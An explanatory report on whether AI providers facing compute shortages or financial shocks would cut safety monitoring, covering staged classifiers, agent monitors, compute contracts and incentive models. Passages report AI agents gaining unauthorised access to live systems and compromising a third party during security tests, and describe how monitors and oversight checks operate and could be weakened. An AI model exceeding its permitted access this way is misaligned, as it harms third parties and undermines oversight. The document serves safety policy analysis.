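# Surge capacity and contract design for AI safety work when computing power is short

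## Computing power, safety work and how capacity is bought

Surge capacity is extra capacity that an organisation can bring into use quickly when demand jumps. Hospitals keep spare beds for this purpose, and electricity systems keep standby generators. Companies that sell access to AI models, known as providers, face a similar problem because they use the same chips to serve customers, train new models and check for misuse. When chips run short, some of this work has to wait, possibly including the misuse checks.

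Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity on which AI models train and run. Training is the long process that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim said that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to a hundred times the compute. Heim also cited reports that research and development take the majority of AI companies' compute, something like 60%. So a provider short of chips for its customers could free some up by cutting research, not only safety work.

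Safety capacity is the compute and staff that a provider keeps for limiting harm from its models. Following one request is the easiest way to see what it consists of.

### From request to answer

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the checks around it. Suppose a customer asks Astra for help with network software. The model starts to produce an answer piece by piece, a process called inference. A fast classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) decides whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model determines what kind of danger, if any, the answer poses and blocks it if the risk is high.

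For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs additional classifiers on Astra's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the customer mid-answer while a separate check is applied to the content. The answer then either resumes or ends there.

When a customer asks Astra to work as an agent, running commands and changing files, another monitor checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that it has gone beyond its instructions. This monitor runs alongside the work and can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI also says this monitoring comes at "significant compute cost".

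Every step so far is automatic. Once an account has crossed a risk threshold, it may go to a deeper automated review and in certain cases to a manual one. OpenAI can then restrict or ban it. Staff also write the rules and build the classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team for this work that includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

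Providers check traffic in stages because this uses less compute. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that their successor adds roughly 1%, because a probe that needs very little compute screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

A staged design also lets a provider adjust how much compute the checks use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of such checks for Google's Gemini models, pairs a probe with a language model that takes more compute to run, and sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The extra compute depends on the share of exchanges that score between the thresholds. A provider short of chips could narrow that band when demand is high, and most customers would see no difference. This is an inference from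 the design, not a report of what a provider has done.

### Which safety work can wait

A check meant to stop an answer has to run before the answer goes out. Amazon Web Services lets customers run the same filter in two ways, described in its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The synchronous setting holds back each piece of text until the filter has scanned it, which delays the answer. The asynchronous setting sends text immediately and scans it in the background, so the reader may see something harmful before the filter blocks the rest.

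If the filter loses some of its compute, answers slow down under the synchronous setting, and customers complain. Under the asynchronous setting, answers arrive as fast as ever while the scan falls further behind, and nobody outside the company can tell. However, a provider can also fix slow answers by switching off the synchronous check, which makes the service look better than it did before.

Reviewing prompts and answers after the fact is even easier to postpone. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, filters prompts and answers as it processes them and separately looks for signs of repeated abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and then by staff if necessary. Microsoft could review a smaller sample or take longer to review it without changing the product.

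The harm from a delay depends on who is in the queue. Banning a spammer on Thursday instead of Tuesday allows two more days of spam, but someone putting together a cyberattack over many sessions may have finished by then. Later review also catches things that no check on a single answer would. For example, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for activity that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as automated influence campaigns.

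Monitoring means all of this checking, automated or human, during or after the act. Incident response means finding, containing and repairing a harmful event, and it may be needed at any hour. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* breaks the work into steps: detect the activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share the findings. Cutting off an attacker is urgent, but identifying the attacker and publishing a report can usually wait.

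Investigation often means searching old records. For the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators used automated summaries to get through large volumes of conversations. Such work needs computing power for inference as well as people. It also needs the records to have been kept, and Microsoft, for example, does not store prompts for human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring.

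Some incidents start without a malicious user. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests, because a misconfigured outside testing environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's response included new real-time monitoring and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). At OpenAI, agents running a security evaluation compromised a third party's systems. The company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Nobody can schedule the work of responding to such incidents. It may need little capacity on most days and a great deal after an incident, which is the reason to consider surge capacity as well as a steady budget.

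Safety research, the search for better ways to test, train and monitor models, is the easiest kind of safety work to postpone. No customer is waiting for it, and a project that starts three months late leaves no visible gap. Testing that holds up a launch is harder to postpone. For example, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model respects its instructions and limits) that Astra models must pass before wider use inside the company. If OpenAI skimps on these tests, it must either delay the model or break a published commitment.

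### How providers buy compute

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Renters pay for reserved chip capacity and the associated networking and storage, not the buildings, as Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains. How compute is purchased largely determines who goes without when it is short.

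A company that owns its chips cannot lose them to a higher bidder, but it bears the whole risk of misjudging how much computing power it will need. It has idle machines if it builds too much and no quick remedy if it builds too little. Ownership also doesn't determine which part of the company gets the chips. About half of Google's machine-learning compute, for example, goes to its cloud business.

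With reserved capacity, a buyer pays to have an agreed amount available for a set period. The supplier carries the risk of a shortage if the machines are already running, since it has promised them to this buyer, but often they are not running yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, fell behind in 2025 because a developer was late with a data centre. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and that CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. CoreWeave had to lower its revenue forecast for the year, but the customer had to manage without the chips.

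Take-or-pay is a payment term that often accompanies a long reservation. The buyer pays for the agreed amount whether or not it uses it, so it bears the risk of a glut. These commitments help suppliers pay for construction, and CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* attributes the company's financing to tying its spending directly to long-term contracted demand. In a shortage, how well the buyer is protected depends on the terms of the reservation.

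With on-demand purchase, the buyer pays for what it uses and makes no commitment. When the supplier is full, it turns the buyer away, so the buyer bears the risk of a shortage.

Spot capacity is cheaper, but the buyer has a weaker claim to it. The supplier sells idle capacity and can take it back at short notice. The buyer again carries the risk and is among the first to lose capacity when it runs short. That is tolerable for work that can stop and restart, but it makes spot capacity useless for a live safety check. Some model access is sold on similar terms. AWS, for example, runs batch jobs on a best-effort basis and does not guarantee that they will finish.

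Paid priority tiers let customers buy an earlier place in the queue. *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (AWS, 2025) describes a premium-priced Priority tier, whose requests go first when demand is high, and a discounted Flex tier, whose requests go behind standard ones. Anthropic has also sold a priority tier, but it is now limited to organisations with an existing commitment (Anthropic, *Service tiers*). Priority tiers add no chips, so they shift the shortage to customers who paid less.

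Buyers can combine these forms. AWS sells one-month and three-month reservations for some Claude models, and use beyond the reserved amount automatically moves to the pay-as-you-go tier, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026). This is convenient on an ordinary day, but in a shortage only the reserved capacity is safe. The surge requests needed in an emergency wait behind those of everyone who paid for priority.

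AWS and Anthropic built these tiers for customers, not safety teams, but the tiers show that software for ranking requests already exists. A provider could presumably use the same tools to give its own monitoring the highest or lowest priority.

### Why supply cannot catch up within weeks

Heim argues that AI companies cannot grow tenfold or a hundredfold at short notice, as software companies are used to doing, because each link in their supply chain is a physical industry with its own reasons for caution. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, which planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and still had customers asking for more. TSMC does not build on the strength of customers' hopes, because a partly idle chip factory can ruin its owner. Heim puts the threshold for that danger at about 80% use. Memory makers want to expand but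 lack the clean rooms, and the few firms that can build such factories are fully booked. Data centres need electricity, often from gas turbines, and turbine makers are wary of a sudden boom after a decade of flat sales.

Even finished chips take time to put into use. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months after hardware was delivered to earn the first revenue from it, although by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI assumed a lag of one or two quarters after sale when it estimated how much of the world's AI compute was running. The largest buyers order their chips years ahead.

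Within a few weeks, a provider can get much more compute only from existing machines that someone else is using or could use. In 2026, Anthropic did this when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals are rare. The existing machines that are easiest for a provider to get are its own, and some of those are running safety work.

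### Two kinds of pressure

A demand shock is a sudden rise in requests beyond a provider's available capacity. Anthropic's experience in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly a typical example. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, far faster than anyone can build data centres, and it tightened usage limits at peak hours. A financial shock is a sudden fall in a provider's revenue or funding while its bills stay fixed.

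Demand shocks and financial shocks affect safety work differently. In a demand shock, the provider may have plenty of money but too few chips, and every chip it moves from monitoring to customers can bring in revenue immediately. In a financial shock, it may have chips to spare. If it rents them under take-or-pay contracts, switching off a monitor saves almost nothing unless it can resell the capacity, because it owes the same amount whether or not it uses the chips. Salaries are easier to cut, so the cuts would probably fall first on investigators and researchers. This is an inference from the contract terms, and a provider that pays on demand would save money by switching off a monitor.

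A customer on a flat monthly subscription who uses a model ten times as much as another customer costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same. A provider that signs long-term purchase commitments during a boom still owes the money if the boom ends.

Would a provider under either kind of pressure cut its safety capacity? If it might, which contracts, legal rules or public reserves of compute would keep safety work running?

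## Why a provider under pressure might cut safety work, and why it might not

Simple reasoning about incentives doesn't settle whether a provider short of computing power would cut safety work. It might run less monitoring because the chips could earn more from other work and few people would notice. Or it might leave monitoring alone because the saving is small and a scandal would be expensive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, contains support for both views.

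### The case for expecting cuts

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It built its own software to decide which work runs on which chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that, at one Amazon data centre cluster, Anthropic used some of the chips for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers were busier. Anthropic could pause a batch of misuse reviews in the same way, though this is an inference because Albergotti reported only on training.

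In a shared pool, every hour of monitoring has an opportunity cost, which is what the chip would have earned in its best other use. A shortage raises this cost even if electricity and rent stay the same. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, up from $0.40 in early 2025. That average includes research, which brings in no immediate revenue. First-half revenue was $16.29 billion, or almost $7 for each dollar of the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers. Neither figure measures what one more chip-hour would earn, but with customers waiting, it would probably earn well above its cost.

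Much of the harm that monitoring prevents would fall on people outside the company. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. The provider may pay compensation and lose business, but it cannot lose more than it owns. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses that the company and its insurers could not pay. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote at length about dangers to shareholders and little about dangers to everyone else. That focus is normal in a document addressed to shareholders, but a manager who thinks only about shareholders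 when allocating chips would also overlook the dangers to everyone else.

Weaker monitoring is also hard to detect, since customers wouldn't notice if a provider reviewed fewer conversations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic itself lists the possibility of someone inadvertently disabling its classifiers and monitoring systems. Outsiders would have at least as much trouble spotting a deliberate reduction in monitoring.

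Safety work can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose traffic doubles and the monitoring team asks for twice the compute, but managers tell it to wait until the next data centre opens. The team's budget stays the same, so each request gets half the scrutiny.

Competition makes it less attractive to take chips from research instead of safety work. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A provider that pauses research to serve current customers may therefore have little to sell them next year. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. A manager who believes this has a reason to cut safety work before research.

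### The case against

Cutting safety work would save little computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% of the bill on serving paying customers. Moving a tenth of the research and internal share to customers would increase serving capacity by about a quarter, while switching off Anthropic's newest classifiers would free only about 1%. Other kinds of monitoring use more, but a provider that urgently needs capacity could free far more from research.

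Losing a large customer could easily cost a provider more than the cut saves. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and that about 80% of its revenue came from usage-based sales. If the two customers are the same size, each brings in about $1.6 billion in half a year. Selling 1% more capacity at average prices would bring in about $160 million. On these rough numbers, switching off the classifiers pays only if it raises the chance of losing one such customer by less than ten percentage points. A customer that pays by usage can leave quickly, but it has to learn of the cut first, so this argument is much weaker for monitoring that customers cannot see.

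Providers also face lawsuits. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic is unsure whether the liability limits in its contracts will hold up, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). A provider that cannot count on those limits has more reason to be careful. A message in which a manager turned down a monitor to sell more capacity could also be used against the provider in court.

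As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty under Delaware law to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. However, this duty does not require a specific amount of monitoring, and the board could argue that serving more customers also benefits the public. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of its seven directors, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

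The people who run a provider may care about safety for its own sake. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such a promise is easy to make. Better evidence is Anthropic's disclosure, reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns while racing to meet demand for Claude. But this evidence is limited too, because chips that are not training a model can serve customers. During a shortage, delaying a training run may bring in money for a while, whereas monitoring only uses up capacity.

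Cuts can also be expensive if staff leave over them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee. Some joined because of the company's position on safety, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is concern about catastrophic risk within the company. If a cut to monitoring led even a few dozen engineers to resign, the company could lose more than it gained from the freed chips. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing downplays how much it is willing to give up for safety, which would make sense for a company addressing investors. If he is right, Anthropic is less likely to cut safety work than the filing suggests.

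### What the last hour of monitoring is worth

An invented example shows where the two cases differ. A provider's least useful chip-hour of monitoring prevents $10 of expected harm, which is the cost of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up. The provider would bear $3.50 of that harm in damages and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining $6.50.

On an ordinary day, the provider could sell the hour to a customer for $2.75. Monitoring is worth $3.50 to it, so it keeps monitoring. Then demand jumps and the hour would sell for $4.08, while monitoring remains as useful as before. A provider that counts only its own gains and losses now does 58 cents better by selling, so it cuts the hour of monitoring. Society gains a sale worth $4.08 and suffers $10 of extra expected harm, a net loss of $5.92.

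Below $3.50, the provider keeps the hour of monitoring, which is also best for society. Between $3.50 and $10, the provider gains by cutting the hour, but society would be better off if the provider kept it. Above $10, cutting it is best for society too, if the price measures what the sale is worth. So some cuts to monitoring in a shortage would be sensible. For example, a hospital might need the capacity more than the provider needs one more check for spam.

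The example concerns only the last hour of monitoring. The first hours catch the most dangerous activity, and each prevents far more than $10 of harm. At a price of $4.08, the provider would cut only the hours that prevent less than about $11.66 of harm, because 35% of $11.66 is $4.08. We should therefore expect the provider to reduce monitoring gradually rather than stop it suddenly, which also makes the cuts harder to detect.

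Modest changes to the numbers reverse the result. Each row of the table changes one assumption. The first six rows start from the busy day, when the provider would otherwise cut the hour, and the last two start from the ordinary day, when it would otherwise keep it.

| Changed assumption | What the provider compares | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It bears 45% of the harm, not 35% | $4.50 of harm against a $4.08 sale | Keeps the hour |
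| The surge brings more dangerous traffic, so the hour prevents $12 of harm | $4.20 against $4.08 | Keeps the hour |
| It can rent another chip-hour for $3.20 | $3.50 against $3.20 | Keeps the hour and rents another |
| Its last hour of research is worth only $3 | $3 of research against a $4.08 sale | Cuts research instead |
| It must stop 100 hours of service if this hour of monitoring stops | $408 of lost sales against one $4.08 sale | Keeps the hour |
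| A regulator discovers one cut in ten and fines it $8 for each hour cut | $3.50 plus an expected fine of $0.80, against $4.08 | Keeps the hour |
| It underestimates the harm at $7 | $2.45 against $2.75 | Cuts the hour |
| The harm is a rare catastrophe far larger than its assets | $1 against $2.75 | Cuts the hour |

In the last row, the hour of monitoring removes a one-in-100-billion chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which is again $10 of expected harm. If the provider owns $100 billion, it can lose at most a tenth of the damage, or $1 in expectation. By this reasoning, checks for everyday fraud should survive a shortage better than checks for rare disasters, because everyday fraud brings the provider complaints and refunds. The calculation leaves out that the provider's managers would live through the catastrophe too, and some of them think about this a great deal.

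In practice, the main alternatives to cutting monitoring are taking compute from research and renting more chips. A provider will cut monitoring only if it considers monitoring the least valuable remaining use of its compute and extra capacity costs more than monitoring is worth. Anthropic bought extra capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when it had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year deals. Together with a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme, the short-term compute helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

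So Anthropic will pay a lot for extra capacity when it is short, but this does not mean that it protects monitoring. In the example, if a rented hour cost $3.80 instead of $3.20, the provider would cut the last hour of monitoring rather than rent another hour. When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre, it said it would use the capacity primarily to ease limits on paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic has not published how much of its extra capacity, if any, went to safety work.

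The harm that an hour of monitoring prevents may also rise just when chips are scarce. In its November amendment to the filing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which Rijo describes as a trigger for extra safety rules. In the example, if the price rises about 48%, from $2.75 to $4.08, the harm prevented has to rise by only 17% for the provider to keep monitoring. But the provider has to notice that the danger has grown, and it learns this partly from the monitoring.

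### When money runs short instead

A financial shock, unlike a computing shortage, lowers the value of the other work a provider could do with its chips. Customers leave and chips stand idle, so an hour of monitoring displaces no other work.

Whether this makes monitoring cheap depends on the provider's contracts. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic told prospective investors in a September draft that it expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it promised, and it has similar terms with Amazon. By November it reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

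Other reports give different totals. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* gives about $417 billion in minimum payments from the October filing, and MarketWatch estimated potential spending of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the MarketWatch figure and the $518 billion come from different dates and count different things, so neither is a correction of the other. The important figure for monitoring is how much of the bill Anthropic could avoid by using fewer chips, which is very little for most of these contracts.

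A slump is good for automated monitoring in one respect, because the provider gains less by reselling its chips. The invented provider might then be able to resell a chip-hour for only 40 cents, and it owes the rent whether or not it resells. The last hour of monitoring is still worth $3.50 to the provider, so it keeps that hour and has reason to add more, until the last one prevents only about $1.14 of harm. If nobody will take the chips at any price, it could check everything its software can check.

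This reasoning fails if the provider can return or resell the chips. Anthropic can end its deals with SpaceX's AI unit, which owns Colossus, on 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery, these deals cost about $3.1 billion a month. In a slump, Anthropic would probably give up this capacity first, and monitoring would again compete for a smaller pool. A provider that loses customers to a rival can probably resell its chips, because the rival will want them, just as Anthropic wanted Colossus 1. But if the whole industry loses customers, few companies will want idle chips, and using them for monitoring is almost free.

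Staff are different, because a provider that dismisses an investigator stops paying the salary. Suppose an hour of an investigator's work costs $100 and prevents $400 of harm, of which the provider would bear 35%, or $140. In normal times the provider keeps the investigator. But if it is close to default and would pay $1.50 next year to have a dollar today, the $100 counts as $150, which is more than $140, so it lets the investigator go. A provider near bankruptcy also has less to lose from a lawsuit, so it bears a smaller share of the harm.

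The result could be a provider with plenty of automated monitoring and too few people to act on what it finds. A classifier can flag ten times as many accounts in a slump, but this helps little if nobody investigates the difficult ones. Anthropic already warns that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with its systems. Models can take over some of this work, and idle chips make that cheaper, but a person still has to be responsible for the decision to cut off a large customer or call the police.

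Anthropic does not look close to such a crisis. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale in November raised about $79 billion more. Together, these would cover the next year's commitments three times.

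Anthropic's bills will grow, though. Tom's Hardware estimated that its five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion a year, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that if demand doesn't keep up with the new capacity, Anthropic will be paying for idle computers. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so the rating agency also sees some risk. A smaller provider with similar contracts and less cash would face the difficult choices sooner.

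A demand shock can also lead to a financial one. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A provider that is short today therefore signs contracts for chips that arrive a year or more later, and buys expensive short-term capacity in the meantime. If demand has fallen by the time the new chips arrive, the provider has already spent cash on short-term capacity and owes more for chips it doesn't need. Monitoring could then lose compute in the first year, during the shortage, and investigators in the second, when the provider has to cut spending.

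### What racing models predict when compute prices change

The discussion so far has considered how the price of compute affects a single provider. The price also affects that provider's competitors, which can change whether it cuts safety work. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Their model covers the development of a new technology, not the monitoring of one that customers already use.

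In the model, a developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost. Each developer chooses how much compute to buy for each purpose, knowing that the others are doing the same. In simplified notation, the two production rules are:

performance = B × P^β

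safety = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ

P and S are the compute used for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive that compute is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one.

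Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. Performance rises by a factor of 2^β, which makes safety harder to achieve, while the extra safety spending makes it easier. The combined effect is to multiply the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, this factor is about 0.84, which lowers a 90% chance of avoiding disaster to about 88%. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is about 1.19 and the chance rises to between 91% and 92%. Expensive compute has the opposite effect because developers buy less for both purposes, so it makes disaster less likely in the first example and more likely in the second.

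This can be true alongside the earlier example, in which a higher price made the provider cut monitoring, because the two describe different periods. Over a few years, expensive compute may slow the development of dangerous capabilities, which could outweigh a smaller safety budget. Over a few weeks, the models already exist and their performance is fixed, so taking compute away from safety reduces protection without reducing the danger. In the safety equation above, with performance fixed and α at 0.5, a 20% cut in safety compute lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about 11%. This short-run case extends the equation and is not a result in the paper.

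The model also leaves out customers. Its developers buy compute only to win the race and avoid disaster, and no customer offers them $4.08 an hour for it. The model doesn't count harm to people outside the race either, and that harm was half of the problem in the example.

Its results on subsidies are more informative, and some are surprising. A large enough discount for one developer can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as one likes. That developer's competitors then have almost no chance of winning, so it can stop worrying about them and spend on safety. This works only if the developers lose something in a disaster and the prize does not grow with performance. A small discount can make the race more dangerous.

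When one developer is more productive and safety conflicts strongly with performance, subsidising that developer is safer than subsidising its weaker rival, because a weak rival that catches up has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. But in the case that Jensen and colleagues plot, where the subsidy halves the price of compute, giving no subsidy is safer than either.

Subsidising the more careful developer does not reliably reduce the risk of disaster either. If one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the worried developer is better. If their views are closer, that subsidy can increase the risk. If the developers differ instead because one expects a disaster to harm it more, subsidising the less careful one is often safer. Its lead gives it less reason to cut corners, and the careful developer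 does not cut many to catch up.

Jensen and colleagues could not prove these results in general, but they solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each pattern held. They also did not estimate θ for real AI systems, and its value determines whether cheap compute is good or bad for safety. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that cheaper chips alone would lead to safer AI, since a developer can use the discount to race faster. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a level of safety.

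## How much computing power monitoring and incident response need

The newest safety classifiers use so little compute that cutting them would not be worthwhile. Safety research uses enough to be worth diverting to other work, and searching old records after a serious incident could occupy more than half of a provider's chips for a day.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, estimates how the company used its research compute between 13 and 20 July. Soni reported for Reuters that safety work used about 6% of that compute, and 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) says safety work includes alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability (working out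 what happens inside them) and evaluation.

Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use made up about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, safety research took about 4% of the whole bill, or roughly $360 million in six months. Giving that compute to customers would raise serving capacity by about 15%, which would tempt a company that is turning customers away. But Anthropic could free the same amount by cutting the other 94% of its research compute by about a sixteenth.

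Anthropic apparently used an automated classifier to sort the work into categories. According to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, an outsider checking the split would need the category definitions and a fresh run of the classifier on a random subset of the work. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it calls its 6% figure for safety conservative.

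Anthropic also left the compute that runs its safety classifiers out of the 6% figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure therefore describes research and can't be used to work out how much compute Anthropic uses to check its customers' traffic.

Press reports disagree about what the 6% and 12% figures measure. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", which gets both the activity and the total wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* treats the 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used. Soni and IT之家 report it as safety work's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, and they are probably right.

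One week is also a small sample, and safety research's share of compute can change even when the amount of safety work stays the same. If safety researchers use 6 of 100 units of compute and a large training run adds 50 units the following week, their share falls to 4% although they still use 6 units. Anthropic disclosed its own security incidents after the sampled week, so the 6% probably reflects an ordinary week rather than an emergency response.

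Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains. A provider could dismiss safety researchers whose work needs little compute, and the percentage of compute used for safety would hardly change.

### Checking 30,000 agents

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors the AI agents that do research and engineering inside the company. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions.

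Another system reads transcripts of what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a person, according to IT之家. The system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must read between 50 and 100 million a week.

Almost all of this review therefore runs on chips. If a reviewer spends an hour on each of the 50 cases, Anthropic needs little more than one full-time person to handle them. If people had to read all 100,000 flagged transcripts at five minutes each, Anthropic would need about 200 full-time reviewers. A provider that took compute away from the automated review could not find enough staff at short notice to replace it, and would have to leave most of the flagged transcripts unread.

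Anthropic says the monitor covers all of the agents' actions on the platform, but coverage does not measure how well the monitor checks them. A provider could replace a good monitor with a smaller, weaker one and still report 100% coverage. 박정환 notes that checking the oversight figures would require the monitor's detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent testers who try to get past it.

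Anthropic's proposed measures also include how long agent activity waits for review, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This is the measure to watch in a shortage, because review that happens after the activity is the part that can fall behind unnoticed.

These figures show that Anthropic ran the monitoring on a very large scale in a year when it was short of compute. They count decisions and transcripts rather than chip-hours, so we can't calculate from them how much compute the monitoring took.

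### What classifiers add to the bill

Better figures are available for the compute used by classifiers that check what customers send and receive. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that needed a lot of extra compute and an updated version with "moderate" overhead, which was the 23.7% mentioned earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the successor system, acknowledges that overhead of this size made the earlier system less practical to deploy.

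The marketing site OwnYourAI reproduces figures for the relative computing power used by the designs that Anthropic's researchers tried. The table's last column converts these figures into percentage increases in the computing power needed for inference, assuming that the 2025 system's score of 100 corresponds to a 23.7% increase.

| Design | Relative cost | Approximate addition to inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
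| 2025 classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 36% |
| Two stages, with a cheaper classifier first | 27.8 | 6.6% |
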